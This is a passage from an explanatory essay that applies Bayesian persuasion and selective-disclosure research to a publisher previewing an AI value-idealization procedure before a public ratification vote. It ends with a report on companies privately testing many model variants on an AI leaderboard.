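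A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so on average approval is worth slightly more to them than the fallback. Nobody has made a mistake, but A and B leave C's loss out of their calculations, and a majority vote doesn't account for it either.

The averaging rule still limits how often the publisher can persuade any one voter. A voter here approves if their own cause has a probability of at least 1/2.1, or about 0.476. The single-voter ceiling is therefore (1/3)/(1/2.1) = 70%, so each voter can approve at most 70% of the time. But three voters approving at that rate would cast 2.1 yes votes on average, and the publisher needs only two. It gets them by using previews that each persuade exactly two voters.

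### How the winning coalition changes

Alonso and Câmara use the term "win set" for the beliefs at which at least *k* voters approve. With one voter, the win set is convex, meaning that if the voter approves at two beliefs, they also approve at any mixture of them. With several voters, the win set may not be convex, because different people may approve at each belief. In the example, all three fifty-fifty beliefs are in the win set, but their average, one-third on each cause, is not.

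The publisher can choose previews that move voters from their prior to any set of beliefs whose probability-weighted average equals that prior. It can therefore guarantee that the proposal passes whenever the prior lies in the convex hull of the win set, which is the smallest convex set containing every belief at which the proposal would pass.

If the prior lies outside the hull, the best plan has two stages. A "collective" experiment moves everyone's belief either to a point on the hull or to a belief at which enough voters to block the proposal see no chance of an outcome they want. After good news, a "targeted" experiment splits the belief again, so that each further preview wins some coalition. The chance of approval is

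*d*₋ / (*d*₋ + *d*₊),

where *d*₊ is the distance from the prior to the hull and *d*₋ the distance to the rejecting belief. The publisher chooses the direction that makes this as large as possible. For the single voter with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), the same 60% as before.

### Voters who would agree if they knew the truth

The three voters above want different things, and a publisher can use those differences to its advantage. But in Alonso and Câmara's second example, a majority can end up worse off even though all the voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order and would vote the same way if they knew the facts.

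They present this example as a diagram. An invented case with numbers shows how it works. Suppose a procedure is sound with probability 0.4, over-cautious with probability 0.2, so that it would waste great opportunities, and rigid with probability 0.4, so that it would make today's mistakes permanent. The voters value these outcomes as follows:

| | Sound | Over-cautious | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
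| Voter A | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Voter B | +1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Voter C | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With no preview, all three vote no. Under full disclosure, all three approve a sound procedure and reject the others, and each expects +0.4.

The publisher's best plan under majority rule uses three previews. The first shows that the procedure is not rigid and leaves it equally likely to be sound or over-cautious. A is barely willing to approve, C is glad to, and B refuses. The second shows that the procedure is not over-cautious and leaves a one-third chance that it is rigid. B is barely willing to approve, C is glad to, and A refuses. The third shows that the procedure is rigid, and everybody votes no.

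To produce those beliefs, the publisher shows "not rigid" for half of sound procedures and for all over-cautious ones. It shows "not over-cautious" for the other half of sound procedures and for a quarter of rigid ones. The procedure passes with probability 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A expects 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, B expects −0.1, and C expects +0.2. A and B would both be better off with no preview.

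The voters disagree only about how much worse rigidity is than over-caution. This disagreement would not matter if they knew the truth, but the previews make it matter by leaving each voter unsure about the flaw that voter minds less than the other voters do.

### Requiring more votes

These losses follow from a general result that Alonso and Câmara proved. Under any rule short of unanimity, the publisher's best experiment leaves at most *k* − 1 voters better off than they would be with no preview. If *k* voters all gained, the publisher could make its previews slightly less informative, keep those voters willing to approve, and win more often. The remaining voters, at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them, gain nothing or lose, and under simple majority they are a majority. They strictly lose whenever the publisher's best experiment has to win different coalitions with different previews. Under unanimity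 nobody loses on average, because each voter can veto.

If a simple majority would reject the proposal without a preview, a majority of voters will do at least as well under unanimity rule as under simple majority rule, no matter how their preferences differ.

Requiring more votes also changes what the publisher discloses. In the invented example, the publisher's best plan under each rule has these results:

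| Rule | Chance of approval | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote needed | 90% | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Two votes needed | 70% | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Three votes needed | 65% | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Full disclosure, any rule | 40% | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Every voter does better when more votes are required for approval, even C, who is the easiest to persuade. Requiring unanimity stops the publisher from switching between coalitions, but the publisher can still win approval for many bad procedures by telling voters only just enough to get their votes.

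Alonso and Câmara proved that if voters rank the outcomes in the same order and would agree under full information, every voter prefers a higher *k*, up to unanimity. The proof treats the electorate as one "representative" voter whom the publisher must persuade. The publisher gets outcomes above some cutoff approved and those below it rejected. It adds the least bad of the bad outcomes first because they reduce the voter's willingness to approve the least. A higher *k* makes the representative voter harder to persuade, which raises the cutoff. Every voter prefers this because they would all want to reject the outcomes at the cutoff.

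If voters rank the outcomes the same way but use different cutoffs, each has a favourite *k* and likes a rule less the further its *k* is from that favourite. A majority still weakly prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority, provided the proposal would fail without a preview. If voters rank the outcomes differently, their preferences over rules may not follow this pattern.

The three causes are a case of that kind, and requiring unanimity there blocks the proposal. Each voter would have to put a probability of at least 0.476 on their own cause, but the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If three equal blocs of voters replaced A, B and C, no public preview could win more than two blocs at once, so any requirement above two-thirds would also block the proposal.

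A demanding rule may also block good proposals. Alonso and Câmara describe a trade-off between control and information, in which a higher *k* draws out better evidence but may lead voters to reject too many proposals. Under unanimity, one voter who dislikes every possible outcome could defeat any proposal, and a national electorate would surely contain such a voter.

Reversing the first example shows another form of this drawback. Suppose that whichever cause the procedure favours, two voters gain 1.1 and one loses 1. With no preview, everyone expects +0.4 and approves. Under full disclosure, one voter always learns that they will lose, and a unanimity rule lets that voter veto the proposal. Full disclosure and unanimity each protected the voters in the original example, but together they would block a proposal here that benefits two of the three voters in every case. A simple majority with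 full disclosure would pass it.

A supermajority above two-thirds looks like a reasonable compromise for a ratification vote, though the right number depends on how the electorate divides, which nobody knows in advance. But voting rules are easy to write down and enforce, unlike a promise by voters to reject anything short of full disclosure.

Alonso and Câmara's results on voters' preferences over rules also hold when the publisher learns the truth before choosing the experiment, or cares about the outcome and ranks the possibilities as the voters do. In another version, the publisher runs no experiment and privately shows the facts to an endorser whose preferences are publicly known and who can say anything. A publisher who can choose any endorser does as well as with its best experiment. The ideal endorser is less eager for approval than the publisher but more eager than the voters, and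 tells particular groups that they should vote yes. A publisher who had to give up selective previews might therefore get the same effect by giving a chosen expert panel private access to the simulator.

### Different previews for different voters

So far, everybody has seen the same preview. A publisher who can reach people individually, for example through a personalized feed, has more options. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) compares shared and individual previews for a committee of three whose members all want the same thing. The proposal passes with two votes. As in the single-voter case, it is good with probability 0.3, and each member approves it if they put that probability at 0.5 or more.

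| How the publisher reports | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One public report | 60% |
| A separate, independent report to each member | 58% |
| Coordinated private reports | 75% |

In the coordinated plan, all three members get a favourable report if the proposal is good. If it is bad, then 9/14 of the time the publisher sends favourable reports to two members, chosen at random, and an unfavourable one to the third. The rest of the time all three get unfavourable reports. Each member sees a favourable report 3/7 of the time when the proposal is bad, as under the public plan, so a favourable report is just as convincing. But under the public plan, a favourable report on a bad proposal wins all three votes when two would be enough. The coordinated plan wins only the two it needs each time, so it can get bad proposals passed more often.

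This works on "sincere" voters, who vote as if the choice were theirs alone. A strategic voter considers when their own vote would change the outcome. Suppose a strategic voter gets a favourable report and assumes that the others follow theirs. If the proposal is good, the others have favourable reports too and it will pass anyway. The strategic voter's vote is decisive only if the proposal is bad, so voting no is better. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

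Kerman and colleagues found that the publisher's best response is to win one vote more than necessary, so that nobody is ever decisive. With three voters, this means winning all three, which is no better than a public report. In a large electorate, one spare vote costs almost nothing. If *s* is the share of votes needed and *p* the prior, the chance of approval with coordinated private reports approaches *p*(1 + *s*)/*s*, or 100% if that is more than 1. For a prior of 0.3, the formula gives:

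| Share of votes needed | Public report | Coordinated private reports |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% | 90% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 75% |
| Three-quarters | 60% | 70% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

When voters want the same thing, requiring a supermajority does not weaken public previews, but it removes much of the advantage of private ones.

These figures rest on the assumption that people vote according to what they believe after reading their own report. Without that assumption, the publisher could do even better. In the published version of the paper, *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (2024), Kerman and colleagues note that in the publisher's best equilibrium everyone votes yes whichever report they receive, since no single voter can change the result, but they set this equilibrium aside as unappealing.

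Private reports can have a much larger advantage when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely outcomes. Each outcome gives +1/2 to a different pair of voters and −1 to the other two pairs, and the seventh voter gains from all three. No public report can secure the four votes needed to win, because a pair approves only if its own outcome has a probability of at least two-thirds, and two outcomes can't both be that likely.

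Private reports secure ratification every time. The publisher always advises a yes vote to the three people who gain and to one of the four losers, picked at random. A member of a pair who gets this advice has a two-thirds probability of being a winner, which is just enough to justify voting yes. Considering only the cases where their vote is decisive doesn't protect these voters. Exactly four people vote yes every time, so each yes vote is always decisive and a voter learns nothing new by assuming it is. Six of the seven voters each have an expected loss of half a unit.

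Chan, Li and Wang (2015) found the same pattern for voters who differ in how much convincing they need. The publisher's best private messages form several different winning coalitions, and voters can't tell which one they are in.

A veto can remove the advantage of private reports without requiring everyone's consent. In *Information design for weighted voting*, Kerman and Tenev (2024) studied voters with unequal numbers of votes and proved that, if the voters are sincere, public communication is the sender's best option exactly when somebody holds a veto. In their example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve a takeover, which the shareholders think has a one-third chance of being profitable. If they have 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and approval takes four, private reports win approval 11/12 of the time. If the largest shareholder buys one more vote, nothing can pass without that person,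 and the figure drops to 2/3, the same as for a public report. For a ratification vote, this suggests giving an elected assembly a veto alongside the public vote, although the publisher could still persuade the assembly selectively.

### How hard is it to find the best preview?

A publisher also has to work out which previews to use. In the computer science paper *Persuading Voters* (which shares its main title with Alonso and Câmara's paper), Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) asked how hard that is with many voters and many possible outcomes. They assumed that voters judge by their own payoffs and ignore how others vote.

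Private reports are easy to design. For each voter, the publisher only has to decide how often to send a favourable report under each outcome, while keeping the report convincing to that voter. It can then arrange for enough favourable reports to arrive together. Castiglioni and colleagues wrote this as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and showed that a computer can solve it in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

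Public reports are much harder to optimize because a single public belief has to satisfy enough voters at once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the publisher any fixed fraction of the best achievable chance of winning, even with only two candidates. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) The proof uses the known hard problem of finding, in a collection of sets, a given number of sets that share at least a given number of elements. The sets correspond to the outcomes that different voters can accept, and the publisher has to find a group of outcomes acceptable to enough voters.

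This is weak protection because it concerns the hardest cases. A publisher facing three blocs and three outcomes could work out the best preview by hand. Castiglioni and Gatti also describe earlier work that gives a polynomial-time method for public reports if the publisher has some votes to spare and voters will follow advice that is very slightly against their interests. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) showed that if only the second condition holds, finding a nearly optimal public report still takes more than polynomial time, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. A publisher who has to address everyone at once may therefore miss its best option, but one who can send private reports probably won't.

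### When voters have evidence of their own

The voters above know only what the publisher shows them. Real voters would also have bits of evidence from elsewhere, and these can add up in a large electorate. According to Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent.

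Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, asked whether a social media platform could overturn this result by sending each user a separate message. Their voters are sincere and initially consider both options equally likely to be better. Suppose each voter's own evidence is 55% accurate and the platform wants option A to win. If A is better, the platform tells everyone so. If B is better, it tells each user "A is better" with probability 70% and "B is better" otherwise. After reading "A is better", even a voter whose own evidence favours B thinks A is 54% likely to be better. About 70% of a large electorate therefore votes for A when B is better, so A always wins. If a single voter receiving these messages made the decision alone, B would be chosen 30% of the time when it was better.

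If voters' own independent evidence is more than about 71% accurate (exactly √2/2), no messages of this kind can change the result. Between two-thirds and 71%, the platform can win only with messages that err more often towards the option it opposes. Messages for A, the option it favours, must be rare and strong enough to convert people whose evidence points to B, while messages for B must be too weak to convert anybody. Auditors who looked only for errors in A's favour would miss this strategy.

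The even starting odds matter here. For the procedure with a prior of 0.3, if voters have no evidence of their own, independent reports can persuade at most 3/7 of a large electorate to approve a bad procedure. To win a majority, the publisher would need to coordinate the reports.

*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) studies strategic voters in a large election. Some are partisans who always vote the same way. The rest want the proposal if it is good but differ in how much convincing they need. Every voter has some independent private evidence. If nobody sends them extra information, the election almost certainly produces the result that informed voters would have chosen.

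A public preview does not change this result. It moves voters' shared starting belief from, say, 0.3 to 0.6, but this form of the jury theorem holds for any starting belief short of certainty. If a glowing preview inclined everyone to vote yes, the vote could be close only if people's private evidence was mostly bad. Since a single vote matters only when the result is close, a strategic voter discounts the preview and gives more weight to their own evidence. Independent private messages do not change the result either, because they only add to the independent evidence voters already have.

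Coordinated private messages can produce any result at all. A publisher who wants approval in every case can use this plan:

- If the procedure is good, the publisher nearly always sends everyone a favourable report. On rare occasions it sends nearly everyone a blank one, and each voter has a tiny chance of getting an unfavourable report instead.
- If the procedure is bad, the publisher nearly always sends everyone an unfavourable report, and on rare occasions sends everyone a blank one.

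A strategic voter who gets an unfavourable report still approves the procedure, because they consider what would be true if the vote were tied. If the procedure is bad, everybody has the same report, and the vote will be lopsided. If it is good, almost everyone else has a blank report and is relying on private evidence, so the vote will be closer. A tie therefore suggests that the procedure is good. Everyone else with an unfavourable report reasons in the same way, so the bad procedure passes by a landslide, which confirms the assumption that the vote would be lopsided.

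An example with invented numbers shows how strong this inference is. Suppose there are 2,001 voters, the rare occasions happen once in 1,000 times, and the tiny chance is one in a million. If the prior probability that the procedure is good is 0.3, an unfavourable report leaves odds of more than two billion to one that it is bad. Suppose also that 80% vote yes when everyone has an unfavourable report, and 60% when the procedure is good and nearly everyone has a blank one. A tie is then (0.24/0.16)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶, times as likely in the second case, which far exceeds the original odds.

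The averaging rule does not prevent this. A voter's beliefs still have to average to the prior, but the voter acts on what they would believe if the vote were tied, and ties are so rare that the average hardly limits that belief. No report has to be false either, because an unfavourable report on a good procedure could accurately describe one unrepresentative run.

The same plan works regardless of the voters' prior, preferences and private evidence. It also works under supermajority rules, as long as the partisans can't settle the vote by themselves. In a large enough electorate, the publisher needs only a small chance of being bound by its announced plan. In numerical examples by Heese and Lauermann, the method can deliver a chosen result 93% of the time with only 11 voters. With 199 voters it works almost every time, even if 40% of them are sincere.

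But this result shows only what could happen. Heese and Lauermann also proved that the same messages allow another equilibrium, with the same outcome as if everyone knew the truth. They suggest that the manipulated equilibrium is simpler and more robust, but nothing guarantees that voters will follow it. Real voters may not reason this way at all. Gradwohl and colleagues cite research on actual elections, which mostly finds that some voters are strategic but a large majority are not. If every voter were sincere, the plan would backfire, since it involves telling everybody the truth 999 times in 1,000.

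Voters who compare coordinated private reports can discover what the reports conceal. In Kerman and colleagues' committee, three favourable reports together prove the proposal is good, and any other combination proves it is bad. In the seven-voter example, the list of people advised to vote yes reveals the outcome. Heese and Lauermann note that publishing all their messages would reveal the truth almost every time. Requiring every preview to be public would therefore be a strong safeguard against private persuasion, and voters could partly enforce the rule by sharing what they receive.

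### Which results fit a ratification vote?

Alonso and Câmara found that a public preview can decide a vote, while Heese and Lauermann found that it has no effect. Both results can hold because they assume different voters. Alonso and Câmara's voters have no evidence except the preview, so the election has no private information to combine, and the publisher knows what each voter wants. In Heese and Lauermann's main model, the voters together already hold enough evidence to settle the question, and all but the partisans would agree if they knew the answer. The three voters with different causes do not fit Heese and Lauermann's model.

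The assumptions also explain why a supermajority requirement helps in one model and not in the other. In Alonso and Câmara's model, it forces the publisher to satisfy more people with the same preview. In Heese and Lauermann's, the publisher influences voters by changing what they would infer from a close vote, which it can do whatever share of the vote is needed to win.

Public previews would probably have real power over a vote on a value-idealization procedure. The jury theorem protects voters only if their errors are independent, and most people's impressions of such a procedure would come from the same few commentators. If a hundred million people rely on the same misleading article, their combined judgment is no more reliable than one reader's. Voters would have some evidence of their own, since the procedure starts from their values and they know something about those. But they could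 infer little from their current values about what they would value after a long process of idealization, which is why they would want a preview.

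## What if the publisher runs many simulations and shows only some?

A publisher that owns a simulator can rerun a procedure overnight with fresh random choices, keep the results it likes and delete the rest. Every result it releases is genuine. How much the publisher gains from this selection depends on what voters assume about the runs they never see.

### Why hiding results might fail

According to an old argument in economics, a publisher gains nothing by hiding a result. Suppose a simulation gives a procedure a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Everyone knows that the publisher has the score and could prove it, and the publisher wants voters to think it is as high as possible. If publishers always kept quiet, voters would guess 50, so any publisher with a score above 50 would do better to publish. Voters would then take silence to mean a score below 50 and guess 25,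 so publishers with scores between 25 and 50 would want to publish too. Each round of this reasoning lowers the guess, until voters take silence to mean a score of 0 and everyone publishes.

Economists call this unraveling. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces it to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, points out that it requires verifiable evidence, costless disclosure, and common knowledge that the sender has the information.

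Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when voters can't be sure that the sender has any evidence. Silence may then be innocent, and a sender with a poor result can hide among those who have nothing to show. In the scoring example, let *p* be the probability that the publisher has a score. It hides any score below a cutoff *x*, and voters who see nothing estimate the score at

*x* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*x*/100) × (*x*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *x*/100].

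The formula averages over publishers who have no score, where the best guess is 50, and those hiding a score below *x*, where it is *x*/2. The cutoff is about 41 when *p* is 0.5 and 24 when *p* is 0.9. Even when voters are 99% sure that the publisher has a score, the publisher can hide anything below 9.

Even voters who are certain that the publisher ran simulations may have no idea whether it ran three or three thousand.

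### The best three of twenty

The number of runs can matter more than what the previews show. This example is an original calculation, not a published finding. Suppose runs are independent, and each looks attractive with probability 0.8 if the procedure is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The prior is 0.3, as for the single voter earlier. The campaign website has room for three previews, and all three are attractive.

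If the three attractive runs shown were the only ones, each multiplies the odds that the procedure is good by 0.8/0.3. Together they multiply the odds by about 19 and raise the voter's probability from 0.3 to 0.89. If they are the best three of twenty, the voter learns only that at least three of the twenty runs looked attractive. That is almost certain for a good procedure, but it also happens 96.5% of the time for a bad one. The odds therefore rise by a factor of about 1.04, and the voter's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.31.

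| Runs in total | The odds are multiplied by | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.31 |

A voter whose threshold for approval is 0.5 should vote yes if the publisher ran the simulation seven times and no if the publisher ran it eight times, although the website looks the same in both cases.

The limit of three previews matters too. Suppose the website had unlimited space, and voters saw three previews but knew that there had been twenty runs. The other seventeen must have looked bad, because the publisher would have shown any more attractive results. The chance that the procedure is good would then be less than one in 200 million. This is unraveling again, and it works because voters know how many results are missing.

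Voters who don't know how many simulations the publisher ran have to guess. If the total was either three or twenty, the three previews stop being persuasive once a voter puts the probability of twenty above about 26%. An honest publisher that ran only three simulations would also fail to persuade that voter.

### A public preview followed by private runs

A publisher might try to avoid suspicion by announcing one test in advance and making the result public. But it would still own the simulator, so it could run other tests privately. Dai and colleagues built their model around this problem, which they take from the drug industry. Drug companies register some trials before running them, but can conduct others after a drug is approved and withhold the results. Their example is Merck, which delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

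In the model, the sender first commits to a public experiment, and everyone sees the outcome. The sender then privately learns its capacity, which is the number of further experiments it can run. It runs as many as it likes up to that limit, choosing each in light of the last, and discloses whichever outcomes it wants, but it can't fabricate any. The receiver sees only the disclosed outcomes and has to guess the sender's capacity.

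The main example has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. To adapt it to a ballot, suppose a single voter can reject a procedure, adopt it for a trial period or adopt it permanently. The voter rejects the procedure if the probability that it is good is below one-third, chooses a trial if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and adopts the procedure permanently if it is higher. The prior probability that the procedure is good is 0.2.

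With full commitment, the publisher's best test is always favourable for a good procedure and favourable half the time for a bad one. A favourable preview raises the voter's probability that the procedure is good to one-third, just enough for the voter to approve a trial. The preview is favourable 60% of the time, so the publisher's average payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Full disclosure would lead to permanent adoption 20% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.6.

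If the publisher has a spare run, it can respond to a favourable preview by secretly ordering a second simulation that settles whether the procedure is good. If the procedure is good, the publisher releases the proof and gets permanent adoption. If not, it deletes the result and still expects its trial period. But the voter can foresee this. Suppose there is an even chance that the publisher had a spare run. Out of 100 procedures, 60 get a favourable preview, of which 20 are good and 40 are bad. The publisher then releases proof for 10 of the good ones. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are good, so without proof the voter's probability that a procedure is good returns to 0.2, and the voter rejects the trial. Dai and colleagues show that in this case no equilibrium gives the publisher its full 1.2.

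They call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by proving any of the states that the receiver still considers possible. A belief of one-third is not credible, because the publisher would gain by proving that the procedure is good. The same is true of every other belief strictly between 0 and two-thirds. A belief of 0 is credible because the receiver has already ruled out the possibility that the procedure is good. Beliefs of two-thirds or more are credible because the publisher already has the best result it can get.

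The main theorem covers what Dai and colleagues call monotone settings, where the sender always wants a higher action and the receiver has more reason to choose a higher action in better states. If the sender's best experiment leads only to credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives the sender the full commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the sender's capacity. If even one of those beliefs isn't credible, then under some patterns of uncertainty about capacity, every equilibrium falls short of that payoff by at least a fixed amount.

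The proof compares a sender who can run *t* extra experiments with one who can run *t* + 1. The second sender can copy the first, then use the last experiment to find out the truth and disclose it only if that helps. In the ballot example, the additional experiment would be worth at least 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 if the publisher were getting its full payoff. Each further experiment would add another 0.2, so a publisher with sixteen extra experiments would get an average payoff of at least 3.2, which is impossible when the best outcome is worth 3. The assumption that the sender gets its full payoff therefore leads to a contradiction if the receiver thinks that many different capacities are reasonably likely.

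In some cases, reaching that contradiction requires more than two possible capacities. Dai and colleagues give an example with four actions, worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, where the receiver moves up one action when the probability of a good state reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8, and there is a one-third chance that the sender can't run anything beyond an uninformative first test. A sender who can run one more uses a test that always gives a favourable result in a good state and gives one 60% of the time in a bad state, and stays silent if the result is unfavourable. The receiver's belief is 1/2 after a favourable result and 1/4 after silence, exactly as under the best public experiment. The receiver's doubt about whether the sender could run a test partly replaces the noise that the sender would otherwise have to build into the test.

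Voters have no reason to suspect hidden runs if everyone knows the publisher's capacity, meaning how many simulations it can run. A publisher known to have exactly five spare runs can use all five on simulations that reveal nothing and publish every result. Voters then know that nothing is hidden and take the first preview at face value. Dai and colleagues prove that the sender (here, the publisher) gets its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium when its capacity is known, and can get close to it in some equilibrium when one capacity is nearly certain. Metering the publisher's computer would therefore stop the publisher from hiding bad runs, but by itself would also restore the publisher's full power to persuade voters with a carefully chosen first preview.

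### Why suspicion may cost the publisher nothing

An ordinary ratification vote has no trial period. For the voter with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the publisher's best preview leaves a belief of either 0 or 0.5. Extra runs wouldn't help the publisher after either result, because at 0.5 the voter already approves and at 0 no further run could raise the belief. The preview is therefore credible, and the voter has no reason to discount it. Dai and colleagues make this point about the prosecutor, and it also applies to a yes-or-no vote on a procedure.

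This result should also extend to a divided electorate, though the theorem covers only one receiver. In the vote on wilderness, religion and space, every preview wins a majority, so the publisher would have nothing to gain from more runs there either. A publisher who also wanted a large margin of victory would still have something to gain after winning narrowly.

This result depends on two conditions, one of which is that an unfavourable preview is conclusive. The runs in the best-three-of-twenty example are too noisy for that. If the publisher announced a single public run of that kind and it looked bad, the voter's probability would drop only to 0.11, not to 0. The publisher would keep running simulations in private, and voters would have to allow for that.

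The result also holds in only some equilibria. When there is no upper limit on how many experiments the sender might run, Dai and colleagues find another equilibrium in which the sender discloses everything at the start. The receiver assumes that a hidden result has settled whatever the evidence leaves open in the worst way. The sender can never prove otherwise, because it might always have run one more experiment. In the yes-or-no vote, this would cut the publisher's chance of approval from 60% to 30%. Voters wouldn't need to promise to reject anything uncertain, because they would already believe the worst. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium an electorate would end up in.

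The publisher may not need a public first test. In Arieli and Stewart's model, every experiment is private and the receiver doesn't know how many there were, but the sender can still get its full commitment payoff. When its preferences don't depend on the facts, it can repeat one test as many times as it can and show the best result. The test has to be stricter than the one it would have used in public, to make up for the repetition.

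Applying their method to the voter with a prior of 0.3 shows how much stricter the test must be. Suppose the publisher always gets at least one run, and after each run there is a 10% chance that it has to stop, so it gets ten on average. Its test always favours a good procedure and favours a bad one only 7% of the time. A single run with a favourable result would raise the voter's probability from 0.3 to 0.86. But because the publisher can try repeatedly, a bad procedure gets at least one favourable result 3/7 of the time. A voter who correctly allows for this ends up at exactly 0.5, which is just enough to vote for ratification, and the publisher wins 60% of the time as before.

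In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver can draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure, and can even refuse to believe a proof. This is why the sender can do as well as with commitment in cases where Dai and colleagues say it can't. The disagreement doesn't affect the yes-or-no vote, where the sender gets its full payoff even under the stricter assumption. The all-private version does, however, require voters to be sure that the publisher could run at least one simulation. If they allow a 5% chance that it could run none, the publisher's best chance of approval drops to 57%. Voters have to count silence against a procedure, so a good one would fail whenever its publisher had been unable to test it.

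### When suspicion improves the evidence

Suspicion helps voters most when the publisher has something left to gain. Lou's example is an assistant professor asking a dean for a raise. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good, and will give a small raise if that estimate reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to the professor and the big one 1.2. If all the professor's tests were public, the best test would always give a favourable result for good research and would give one for bad research 3/8 of the time. The professor would then get a small raise half the time.

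If the professor can test in private, the dean stops trusting that result. Lou assumes that the professor must show results in order but can leave off the most recent ones. So after one success, the professor would secretly try for conclusive proof and say nothing if the attempt failed. The professor's best response is a much stricter test, which bad research passes only 1/16 of the time. Passing it earns a big raise, and no further test could improve on that. By the averaging rule, research passes 25% of the time (Lou's preliminary draft gives 40%, which is inconsistent with the test it describes). The professor's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the dean gives far fewer raises for bad research.

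Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, reach a similar conclusion when each experiment costs the sender something. Setting aside equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium, the sender persuades less often than with public experiments, and the receiver gets better information. Decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise. This is more encouraging for voters than Arieli and Stewart's result, but it relies on cost to restrain the sender, whereas their model has free experiments and a random limit on how many the sender can run. Simulating how billions of people would reflect might be very expensive, but rerunning a finished simulator with new random choices could be cheap, so it isn't clear which model fits better.

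A publisher may also have to use whatever noisy simulator it has rather than design the test. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, found that a sender who can hide bad signals can still persuade by showing enough good ones, if each is precise enough. In the best-three-of-twenty example, a voter who knows there were twenty runs would need to see seven attractive previews to be persuaded. The best seven raise the probability to 0.52, while the best six raise it only to 0.42.

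### Trimming a large archive

A publisher with thousands of runs can make a bad procedure's record look like a good one's by releasing the attractive results along with a few of the unattractive ones. This selection is less obvious than showing only attractive results, because the unattractive ones make the release look honest. With the same probabilities as before, 800 runs of a bad procedure would produce about 240 attractive results and 560 unattractive ones. If the publisher releases all 240 and only 60 of the rest, 80% of the 300 released results are attractive, the same share that a good procedure would produce.

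Gao studied this kind of imitation when the sender has a great deal of data and the receiver doesn't know how much. In Gao's example, a sender wants to prove that a rain-forecasting algorithm is good. Correct forecasts of no rain make up 60% of the good algorithm's record and 40% of the bad one's. Someone with 900 results from the bad algorithm has 360 correct forecasts of no rain, and can combine them with a selection of the other results to make a perfect copy of 600 results from the good one. The sender therefore needs 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much data as the copy contains. Gao proves that in general only the result with the largest such ratio matters. For the simulated procedure, attractive runs have the largest ratio, which is 8/3.

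The size of a release is therefore evidence in itself. Gao works out a case in which the receiver starts out 50% confident that the algorithm is good and thinks the sender most likely has a middling amount of data. If the released data look exactly right for a good algorithm and amount to more than two-thirds of the maximum a sender could have, the receiver can be certain that the algorithm is good, because a sender with a bad one could not have that much left after trimming the data to look good. If the data look equally good but amount to less than a third of the maximum, the receiver's confidence drops to 31%, because they are more likely to have come from a sender with a bad algorithm and plenty of data.

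Compared with full disclosure, selective disclosure benefits senders who have bad results and a lot of data. It hurts those with good results and little data, who disclose everything and still face suspicion. In a ratification vote, a university group with only fifty runs of a good procedure might look less convincing than a company that published a selection from fifty thousand runs of a bad one. Nobody could detect the selection by studying the release. Gao notes that an observer needs some idea of how much data the sender ought to have.

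### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have already had the chance to choose among private test results. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies care about a great deal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March 2025, while academic labs had none.

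Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

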